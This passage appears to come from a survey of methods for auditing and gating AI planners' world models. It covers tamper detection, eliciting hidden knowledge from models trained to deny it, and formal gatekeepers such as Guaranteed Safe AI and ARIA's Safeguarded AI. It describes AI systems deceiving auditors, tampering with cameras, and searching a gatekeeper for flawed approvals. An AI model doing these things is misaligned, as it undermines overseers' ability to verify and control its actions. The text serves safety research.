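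The researchers built three more datasets. One contains stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. In another, the task is to judge whether a text meets a condition, based on changes made to the text. In the last, the task is to judge whether a function is correct, based on a limited set of tests. The prediction score in the table is the chance that the model ranks an example whose measurements are all positive above one whose measurements are not all positive, so guessing would score 0.5.

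| Dataset | Training examples | Prediction score | Success at detecting tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | 3,825 | 0.91 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text conditions | 5,313 | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but fell short of a detector trained on true answers |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 0.80 | No method beat the baselines |

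Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently. In one place they say the results fall well short of those from a detector trained on the true answers, and in another they say the results come close. The stories give clearer evidence that clean data can mislead. When the researchers trained a detector's final layer only on trusted examples, the detector did significantly worse than guessing, so it tended to rank successful deceptions above real profits.

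The method that worked best on the stories looks for signs of failed tampering. For example, if only one of the arm's two cameras has a photograph in front of it, their measurements conflict. The method trains a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to separate cases with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. The probe may then also detect successful tampering, which could leave similar traces inside the predictor even when the measurements agree.

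This requires examples of failed tampering, and some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence when they fail. The text and function datasets have no cases where a conflict is strong evidence of tampering, which might explain the weaker results. The method could also raise a false alarm when the agent successfully protects its cameras from someone else, because that case also involves attempted tampering.

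The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes another approach, for distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. One way is to examine why the predictor outputs agreeing measurements. They ordinarily agree because the diamond is there, but under tampering they agree for some other reason. Roger and colleagues tried a simple version, which stops training the overall verdict on untrusted examples with a negative measurement, but it performed poorly on the stories.

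### Recovering knowledge from language models

Researchers can also create the problem deliberately by training a language model to give answers that conflict with what it has learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as prompts containing the name "Bob". They tested whether linear probes could still find the correct answer inside the network. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), which studies how a video model represents actions and their outcomes, probes in the middle layers often found the model's knowledge regardless of its final output.

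This is encouraging for an objective that reads internal variables, since a model could still contain the correct information when its output was wrong. But the researchers added the errors by fine-tuning models that already had the relevant knowledge. That may make the correct answer easier to find than in a predictor that had never used human concepts.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which led it to reveal the secret. These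 techniques don't need access to the network's internal state, but they do need a model that answers in words, and the arm's predictor may output only images.

Some 2026 methods examine the model's internals. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the output, and uses them to bring out the hidden answer. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, since a method that always reported hidden knowledge would score 100%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report on the model's internal states, whereas earlier work trained a separate decoder.

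*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the feedback instead. It tells the model during training how capable its evaluator is, across a range of levels, and then asks for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. The model could learn that better evaluators reward more accurate answers, or it could learn only how the evaluators in the range behave and then imitate a slightly better one. The training data is consistent with both, so the method relies on the model generalizing as intended.

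These results help more with language models that use familiar concepts than with planners that use unfamiliar ones. The 2026 theorem shows what feedback on answers alone can't guarantee, and the experiments show that researchers can often recover correct information when they know what they are looking for. For the robot arm, engineers would still have to show that a probe for "cup on the shelf" tracks where the cup actually is when the camera is wrong.

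They would also have to show that it does so for the plans a search selects. Suppose 100 of the arm's candidate plans involve tampering, all with higher predicted scores than any legitimate plan, and a detector catches 95 of them. The planner will then choose one of the five the detector missed. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets in which nothing was trying to evade detection, and they recommend testing detectors against agents with an incentive to evade them.

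## Testing the model against the world

A probe that reads the right variable will still give wrong scores if the model mispredicts how actions change that variable. An audit therefore has to check whether changing the action has the same effect in the model as in reality.

Suppose engineers have recordings of the robot arm releasing cups on a shelf one metre high. In 5% of the recordings, it releases the cup half over the edge.

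| Release | Real height of the cup afterwards | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the shelf | 100 cm | 108 cm | 100 cm |
| Half over the edge | 0 cm | 8 cm | 100 cm |

Model A is better for planning than Model B because it predicts exactly how much difference the arm's release point makes, which Model B doesn't take into account. This is true even though Model A's predictions are always 8 cm too high and Model B's average error across the recordings is only 5 cm.

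Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this with

$$AP = \frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where Δ is the change in the real outcome when the action changes, and Δ̂ is the change the model predicts. A constant bias cancels out, so model A scores 0. Model B scores 1, as does any model that predicts no effect. A model that gets the direction wrong scores above 1.

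Researchers trained TD-MPC2's dynamics predictor on three kinds of data, with 100,000 steps of each, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The first dataset covered the workspace evenly, the second contained only expert demonstrations, and the third added random noise to the expert's actions. The two expert datasets led to similar errors in the predicted state. But the model trained on noisy actions predicted the effects of changing an action more accurately than the one trained only on demonstrations, by about 16% in a cube-pushing task and 48% in a peg-insertion task. The model trained on the evenly distributed data did worst on both measures, probably because the data was spread too thinly.

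Like the training data, an audit needs to include actions the agent wouldn't choose, because recordings of an expert contain few mistakes and a planner's record of its own actions contains few that its model rates poorly.

Measuring Δ exactly requires starting twice from the same state, which is possible only in simulation. On a physical arm, engineers could start from similar positions, choose actions at random, and compare the averages, but this would take many more trials.

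Ordinary prediction error is a poor measure of how useful a model is for planning. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that cutting one-step error by 93% in one environment improved planning less than cutting it by 0.3% in another, though it tested only one small architecture. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes models that predict plausible futures but fail to distinguish actions with different consequences. Its measure of how well a model separates those consequences correlated with planning success at 0.94 or higher across five classes of model.

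### Three gates

Many world models store their predictions as unlabelled numbers, so an auditor needs a probe to extract the height of the cup. If the extracted height is wrong, the model may have mispredicted it, the encoding may never have contained it, or the probe may have misread it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, separates these possibilities with three gates:

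1. **Capture.** Train a probe on encoded observations from the real environment. Check that it can read the task variable from new ones.
2. **Real effects.** Take different actions from the same real starting state. Check that the probe can detect the difference between the real outcomes.
3. **Propagation.** Run the same actions through the model and apply the same probe to the imagined outcomes. Compare the predicted effects with the real ones.

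The auditor chooses the variable, the actions, the time span and the passing thresholds before testing any model. If a model fails either of the first two gates, the result at the third is inconclusive. For example, a probe might reliably tell a cup on the shelf from one on the floor but fail to detect a two-centimetre shift towards the edge. It would then pass the first gate and fail the second, and a poor result at the third could be due to the probe rather than the model.

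The third gate has two reference points. One is the error from predicting that the action has no effect. The other is the probe's error on the real outcome, which shows how well the probe does when no prediction is involved.

### Models that encode a variable but mispredict it

Vakalis applied the gates to LeWorldModel and PreJEPA, two kinds of model that predict in a learned feature space. The tasks were Cheetah, in which a simulated robot runs, and Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object. The auditor changed the actions and compared the effects five steps later. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction of the effects, and a negative value means the model did worse than predicting no effect.

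| Task and model | Training runs | R² of the probe on real outcomes | R² of the model's predictions | Runs reliably below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | 5 | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 |

In the Cheetah test of LeWorldModel, the probe could read the robot's current speed from the encoding with an R² of about 0.6, but the squared error of the predicted effects was four to seven times that of predicting no effect. The model's features as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, but the part of the change that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. A general comparison of predicted and real features would therefore not have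 revealed the problem.

The severe failure appeared in only one of the three Finger Spin runs and didn't recur in PreJEPA, which shrank the effects towards zero. But all 11 runs showed a smaller gap, with the model's predictions reliably worse than the probe's readings of the real outcomes.

Some of that gap may come from the probe, which Vakalis trained on real states and then applied to imagined ones. A reward head trained on real states would have the same problem, so the gap would still matter to a planner. On Cheetah, the LeWorldModel probe also captured only a small part of the real effects, so the second gate's pass is weak.

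A coarser test compares task variables after a rollout without isolating the effect of the action. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, the return on Cheetah fell as the error in these variables grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the error in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had one of the best reward predictions but the worst error in the task variables and a collapsed return, so an engineer checking only predicted rewards would have approved it.

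With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. The models also share one training recipe, and Vakalis tested them on only one task.

LeWorldModel did better than TD-MPC2 on the coarse test, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.84, even though it had learned without rewards. But it failed severely at the third gate, which shows that the two tests measure different things. A running robot's momentum largely determines where it will be in five steps, so a model might predict its position well and still be wrong about the effect of an extra push.

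Many audits of this kind will end without a verdict. LeWorldModel failed the second gate for actions like those of a trained policy when Vakalis tested it on starting states shared with other models. Three separately trained TD-MPC2 models did not reach the third gate. Of the 32 systems Vakalis considered, only the five PreJEPA runs met all the study's original criteria. No one has yet shown that choosing models by their audit results leads to higher returns.

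An auditor can also probe the wrong part of a model. DreamerV3's encoder assigns probabilities to possible codes and then draws one. Vakalis could read the task variable from the numbers that determine the probabilities, but not from the drawn code, the recurrent memory or the two combined. DreamerV3's reward head uses the drawn code and recurrent memory together, though it may be able to extract information from them that a simple probe can't.

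### Disagreement far from the training data

The same study tested how well disagreement among copies of a model ranks its errors. For the five PreJEPA runs, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy, but 0.03 when they were random. This suggests that disagreement is least informative for unfamiliar actions, which a planner's search can easily reach and where warnings of error are most needed.

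An obvious remedy is to add a measure of how far each situation lies from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other model families.

| Model family | Disagreement alone | Disagreement plus distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The added term made both rankings slightly worse. Disagreement is still a useful default for ranking errors, but engineers would have to retest any correction on each new kind of model.

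### Whether the planner or the model caused a failure

Finding an error in the model doesn't prove that the error caused a particular failure, and the agent's own record may not be enough to show whether it did. Zhu and colleagues proved this with a construction that is easy to adapt to the arm.

Suppose the arm has three grips. The first always fails, the second works with probability p, and the third always works. The model wrongly predicts that all three will fail. The planner compares only the first two and uses the first if they tie.

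The arm therefore uses the first grip every time and always fails, as its model predicted. With a correct model, the same planner would choose the second grip and succeed with probability p. A better planner would also consider the third and always succeed. So the model accounts for p of the lost success rate, and the planner accounts for 1 − p.

Engineers should fix the model first if p is 0.9, and the search first if it is 0.1. But the record is the same for every value of p, however long the arm runs, and inspecting all its imagined rollouts doesn't help determine p. The best guess is that each is half to blame. This could be wrong by as much as 0.5, but no method can guarantee a smaller error from the same record.

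Trying the second grip repeatedly resolves the question. A general bound in the paper shows that about 960 attempts with each of the first two grips are enough to estimate the model's share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues also tested attribution on 400 pairs of simulated environments that differed only in an action the agent never took. Testing that action raised attribution accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%.

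This division of blame applies to one particular planner. The model's share can be negative, because a wrong prediction may accidentally lead a limited planner to a better action.

### Accepting a plan only when its advantage exceeds the error

Engineers don't need to settle who was to blame before deciding whether to trust the next plan. Zhu and colleagues compare each proposed plan with a reference behaviour, such as what the agent already does, and accept the plan only if

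$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

S is the plan's estimated advantage in the model, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for the limited number of imagined rollouts. If the advantage is promising but smaller than the bound, the comparison needs further testing. If the plan has no clear advantage even in the model, the agent keeps its reference behaviour.

For a change to a single action at step t of an H-step task, the model's estimate of that action's value can be wrong by at most

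$$b_t = (H-t)\,\varepsilon_r + \tfrac{1}{2}(H-t)(H-t-1)\,R\,\varepsilon_p$$

where R is the largest reward per step, ε_r is the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_p is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states.

With ten steps, rewards of up to 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the ten predicted rewards can be wrong by 0.10 in total. A wrong state after the first action can affect nine later rewards, a wrong state after the second can affect eight, and so on. These add up to 45 and, at 0.01 each, contribute another 0.45, so the bound is 0.55 per action. The model might overrate the new action by 0.55 and underrate the old one by 0.55, so the predicted advantage must exceed 1.10, out of a possible total reward of 10.

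The required advantage falls as the task nears its end, from 0.30 with five steps left to 0.02 at the last step. This rule keeps the full plan and requires a larger advantage, whereas limiting the agent to a safe horizon would shorten its plans.

An agent that departs from the reference only when the rule allows it will do at least as well on average, even if it replans after every step, as long as the bounds hold in every state it might reach. A rejected plan may still be good, because the bound assumes that every error does the greatest possible harm. The paper gives an example in which a model puts all its probability on the wrong states but still values every policy correctly, because the states differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the reward.

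Zhu and colleagues tested the approach in small simulated environments with 16 states and four actions. Across 11,520 requests, accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.1% of cases, while applying the rule did harm in 0.3%. In a second test, the agents kept learning, and every method had the same amount of real experience. Agents without the rule made 44 harmful updates. Agents with the rule made 10 when they collected new evidence evenly and 4 when they collected it where a decision depended on it. The strictest version of the bound sometimes rejected every plan when evidence was scarce.

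### What an audit costs

The rule needs evidence that the model's errors really are as small as the bound assumes. In the most demanding version of the audit, an auditor can put the environment into any state and try every available action n times. If the rewards are known, the audit is large enough when

$$n > \frac{2}{s^2}\left[D\log 2 + \log\frac{4m}{\alpha}\right]$$

where D is the number of states, m is the number of state-action pairs, and α is the accepted risk that the audit's bounds are wrong. The quantity s describes how large an advantage the audit must be able to confirm. It is the advantage left after subtracting the effect of the model's true error, divided by R·H(H−1).

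With 10 states, 50 pairs, s = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the formula requires about 3,000 trials per pair, or 152,000 in total. That seems manageable for a simulator, but the division by H(H−1) makes s = 0.1 a much weaker standard in longer tasks. It corresponds to a remaining advantage of 0.2 out of a possible 2 in a two-step task, but 9 out of a possible 10 in a ten-step task, and almost no plan will have an advantage that large.

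Suppose a plan in the ten-step task has a predicted advantage of 2 and the model's true error is 0.01. The error could account for 0.9 of the advantage, leaving 1.1. Confirming this takes about 204,000 trials per pair, or 10 million in total, because the number of trials grows with the square of the precision required.

Testing plans directly takes far fewer steps than a full audit if there are only a few to check. An auditor could run the plan and the reference behaviour in about 500 pairs of real episodes. If the plan scored 1.1 higher on average, a standard bound would confirm an improvement with 95% confidence. This takes about 10,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the full audit. But each new plan needs fresh episodes, and the bound becomes stricter if the 5% risk has to cover all the plans together. With these numbers, the full audit takes fewer steps after about 350 plans.

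Detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many trials, however the tests are chosen. In the simplest two-step case, Zhu and colleagues prove that any method with an error rate of at most 5% needs at least 17 trials to tell whether an action is better or worse by 0.1, and about 1,700 if the difference is 0.01. The full audit needs many more trials because it has to cover every state and action at once.

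The full audit isn't possible for a robot with a camera, since it can never visit every state. Engineers would have to test a sample of situations and rely on assumptions about the rest.

### The rule in tool-using language models

Zhu and colleagues couldn't list every state in their tests on software tool calls either. A world model suggested a revision to each call and predicted its consequences. The researchers estimated the error bound from a fifth of the requests and tested on the rest.

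The reported average success under the rule was 92% for Qwen3-8B, the same as for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B reached 74% alone and 51% when it always accepted the revision. For Llama, the best simpler rule, which required repeated predictions to agree, reached 80%. Accepting any revision with a positive predicted advantage reached 85%, so much of the reported gain did not depend on subtracting an allowance for error.

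These figures conflict with others in the paper. On BFCL, one of the three benchmarks, always accepting the revision gave Llama a success rate of 22.5%, and the rule accepted 55.6% of the revisions. Even if the rule had accepted every correct revision, and Llama's original calls had been right in all the remaining cases, success could have reached only

$$22.5\% + 44.4\% = 66.9\%$$

The paper reports 78.1%. The highest possible figure would be slightly below the 69.1% that Llama achieved alone.

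The simpler rules have the same problem. On another benchmark, a rule that accepted 99.6% of the revisions is listed at 88.6% success, although accepting all of them gave 66.7%. Rejecting 0.4% of them can't explain a difference of 22 points. The "always accept" results may have come from different revisions. Until the conflict is resolved, the simulated environments are better evidence for the rule than the 92% figure.

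### World models hidden in a policy

A policy trained by trial and error alone has no separate world model to test, but its choices may still reveal what it expects to happen. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the probabilities that govern its environment. The paper also shows how to recover those probabilities from the agent's choices.

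Suppose an auditor wants to know what probability the arm assigns to a cup staying put when released half over the edge. The auditor asks the arm to release ten cups this way and lets it choose between two goals, that at most r cups stay or that more than r stay. Each goal requires a different first movement, which reveals the arm's choice. If the arm assigns each cup a 0.3 probability of staying, the chances of meeting each goal are as follows.

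| r | At most r cups stay | More than r cups stay | Goal the arm should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than r |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most r |

The arm changes its choice at r = 3, which suggests a probability of about 3/10. An arm that wrongly expected 90% of the cups to stay would change at r = 9.

If the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n stages is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

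$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.07. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, it is 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned how likely rare accidents are.

In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some of the goals. The method fails for agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action, because their choices need not depend on the exact probabilities.

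The theorem's main assumption is awkward for an audit because it requires the agent to perform well in the real environment, which guarantees that the recovered model is close to the truth. An arm that is badly wrong about cups at the edge would violate this assumption. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent chooses well according to its own model. The auditor can then use the same questions to find out what the agent believes, and compare the answers with real trials. But a wrong answer could also come from poor planning. The method also needs an agent that accepts new goals, and an arm trained only to shelve cups may not.

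*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the full state. It also simplifies the questions, so the auditor can ask the agent to choose between one run of successes and one run of failures without having to list every combination that adds up to a given total.

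The extension assumes that goals are about the real state of the world, such as a cup being on the shelf. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only its observations can achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot arm that can always produce the right camera image need not know where the cup is.

Testing only the next step isn't enough for implicit models either. Vafa and colleagues (2024), as Vakalis recounts, found that sequence models can pass next-step tests even when the transitions they imply are inconsistent with each other. For example, a model that gives street directions might always suggest a legal next turn, yet give different directions from the same corner depending on the route taken to reach it.

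### Selecting agents that pass the audit

An audit can lose its value when engineers use it to choose among agents. Suppose a company trains 20 agents that all have the same fault, and tests each with its own random sample of actions. If each test has a 5% chance of missing the fault, the chance that at least one agent passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

Testing the winner again with new actions brings the chance of missing its fault back to 5%. The company could also set a stricter threshold in advance to allow for the number of agents.

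Repeating the same test is more dangerous. If engineers keep retraining the arm's model on the 50 release points where it failed, it will eventually predict those 50 correctly, but it may still be wrong about the points between them. Gaggar et al. and Vakalis tested finished models, so their results don't show how reliable their measures would be if engineers trained models to score well on them.

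The method that Zhu and colleagues used for tool calls has a related weakness, because its guarantee is an average over all requests. Suppose the overall chance of accepting a harmful plan is at most 5%. If the rule accepts only 10% of plans, up to half of those it accepts could be harmful. The guarantee also holds only if future requests resemble the ones used to set the bound, and an agent trained to get its plans accepted would produce different requests.

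Auditing every state and action avoids both problems. The audit measures the environment, so its measurements remain valid whatever model or plan the engineers choose afterwards. Zhu and colleagues prove this even for models trained on the audit data. Such a model can't pass by being right about a few test cases, because the audit covers every state and action. In a simulation with eight state-action pairs, one shared audit of 664 trials supported 200 later comparisons. A new audit for each comparison would have taken 350,400 trials.

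An audit can be reused only if the environment stays the same. If wear on the gripper shifts the probabilities by up to 0.01, a plan in the ten-step task needs an extra predicted advantage of 0.9. The arm itself may cause such changes, for example by leaving the shelf wet. Each new estimate of a plan's advantage also needs fresh imagined rollouts, because choosing the plan with the luckiest rollouts would bring back the optimizer's curse.

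The audit also depends on how engineers record the outcome. If they use the arm's own camera, a model passes if it correctly predicts the camera's image, even when the arm produced that image by showing the camera a photograph.

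## Separately built and verified world models

An auditor can get around the photograph by measuring the cup with a sensor the arm can't reach. Several researchers would go further and have a second world model, which the arm neither trained nor controls, decide whether the arm may carry out its plans. The arm would still use its own world model to search for those plans.

If the two models make different mistakes, a plan that exploits an error in the first will usually fail in the second. Suppose the arm's model wrongly predicts that a cup released half over the edge will stay put. A gatekeeper that engineers wrote from the laws of mechanics would predict a fall and block the release, even if the arm had scored it highly.

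### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that add three parts to an agent, which can remain a black box. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the agent's behaviour meets the specification in the world model and, if so, issues a certificate that other people can check.

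For the arm, engineers might specify that a released cup must have at most a 0.1% chance of falling. In their model, a cup falls if its centre ends up past the edge of the shelf. The cup lands where the arm aimed it, apart from a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the arm aims to put the centre 1 cm inside the edge, the cup falls when the error towards the edge is more than two standard deviations. The probability of this is 2.3%, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the arm aims 2 cm inside the edge, the error would have to be more than four standard deviations. The probability is then 0.003%, so the verifier approves the plan.

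The certificate for the second plan guarantees that figure only in the engineers' model. If the real shelf tilts, or the cup's contents shift its centre of gravity, the cup may fall even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a proof shows that a policy always meets the specification for n steps in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. In reality, the policy then meets the specification with a probability of at least

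$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A 99.9% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world, such as a statistical audit.

That evidence also has to cover the plans the agent submits. If the agent can keep submitting plans until one passes, it is searching the gatekeeper's model as well as its own, so even rare wrong approvals become likely to matter. The same is true when a company tests many agents and keeps one that passes.

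Dalrymple and colleagues do remove one source of pressure by requiring a specification that an agent can satisfy completely. An agent that has satisfied it gains nothing from a higher safety score. But the agent still has its own objective. If quick releases near the edge earn the most reward, the arm will favour plans that only just pass, and a small error in the gatekeeper's model matters most for those plans.

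### Building a model that people can check

The gatekeeper's model has to represent what its builders don't know. Suppose the engineers know only that the arm's placement error has a standard deviation of either 0.3 cm or 0.8 cm. If they consider the two equally likely, they can average the chances of a fall under each. A plan that aims 2.4 cm inside the edge then has a 0.07% chance of a fall and passes.

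If they have no basis for assigning probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the verifier has to check both cases and use the worse one. In that case the chance of a fall is 0.13%, so the verifier rejects the plan and the arm has to aim 2.5 cm inside the edge. Aiming one millimetre further in makes little difference here, but in a model with many unknowns the worst case could rule out every useful plan.

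Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes scientists' own models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
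| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The video models in which robots practise are at level 1. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose operating conditions they know well. For messier systems, language models could write the world model as a program that people can read, though making it accurate would be difficult. Deriving a model from physics would take immense computation. Even with perfect physics, scientists would still have to observe facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is toxic.

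People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. Engineers could combine this with a much more detailed model of the machine.

Auditing a separately built world model may still be easier than understanding the agent. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. It doesn't matter if the proof is too long for anyone to read, because people need to trust only the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

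Writing the specification can reintroduce errors the proof was meant to exclude. Engineers can define a fall with a formula, but they may need a neural network to recognize something as vague as harm. The verifier could then correctly prove that the AI will never reach a state the network classifies as harmful, even though the network classifies some harmful states as safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose safeguards that operate while the system runs. A monitor compares new observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system if they don't match. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Engineers can also approve the agent for a limited period, so the verifier has less to prove.

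### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Critics object that a proof is about symbols that may not match the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out errors in the system's logic but couldn't guarantee a safe landing. Self-driving cars face the same problem on ordinary roads, where even the number of nearby people and vehicles may be uncertain.

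Biology is a harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI system that screens genetic sequences before a laboratory makes them. The system would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology this would need "wildly past the state of the art", because scientists don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

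Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system can carry out complex plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

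The first two replies are sound, but they defend a weaker guarantee than critics have in mind. The third shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could obtain or check one. The dangerous system's knowledge might be spread through a network that nobody can interpret. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas a gatekeeper has to be right about every plan it approves.

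Another objection is that formal proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of expert labour. AI is reducing the labour required, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the world model more accurate.

### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, launched Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

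In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

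Ammann adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient. It has moved £18 million from training models to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

The programme now has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and is spending £22 million of it on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, but first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. One of the first-round teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and then built mathematical models of its supply chains. ARIA also reviews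 applications to a smaller funding route in quarterly batches, according to its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals. The programme ends in late 2027.

Software is a natural place to start because a program is already a set of symbols. To prove that a translated program does the same thing as the original, engineers need assumptions about its inputs but not a model of the physical world. In the American research programme HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through their hardware.

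Neither ARIA nor Ammann cites the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. But the main demonstrations will now test verified software, so they won't show whether a gatekeeper can reliably judge an agent's plans for the physical world.

### A predictor without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes learning the gatekeeper's model from data. His Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One component would propose theories that could explain the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

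As a gatekeeper, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Its training would reward accurate predictions whether or not they favour the agent's plan. This removes the main source of errors that favour the agent's objective, although the system could still inherit a bias from data the agent collected.

Keeping several theories also protects against overconfidence. Suppose the system gives a 95% probability to a theory in which a cup half over the edge stays put and 5% to one in which it falls. The overall chance of a fall is 5%, so a 1% limit on that chance blocks the cup's release. A system that kept only the most likely theory would approve it.

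Exact calculations over all possible theories are usually impractical. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability, with more computation bringing the samples closer to the correct distribution. Until the samples are close enough, errors in the approximation may change which actions are approved. For example, the release passes if the network gives the second theory a probability of only 0.5%. A more cautious rule would block any action that a reasonably plausible theory predicts to be harmful, but someone would have to decide how plausible a theory must be to count.

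The system also has to understand "harm" as people do and report what it predicts, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A gatekeeper's predictions affect the world even if it has no goals, because they determine what the agent does. Its training would have to avoid rewarding it for making self-fulfilling predictions.

### Guardrails inside the agent's own model

In Yann LeCun's objective-driven architecture, proposed in 2022, the agent itself evaluates possible actions. A world model predicts the results of those actions, and a cost module scores the results using costs that engineers build in and a trainable critic that estimates future costs. The agent then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner that takes a photograph as its goal, is a simple example.

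LeCun argues that such an agent can be safe by design because some of the built-in costs act as guardrails. Every action has to come from the search, so the agent can't act without taking the guardrails into account. For the arm, the total cost might be

$$C = C_{\text{task}} + 100\,P(\text{the cup falls})$$

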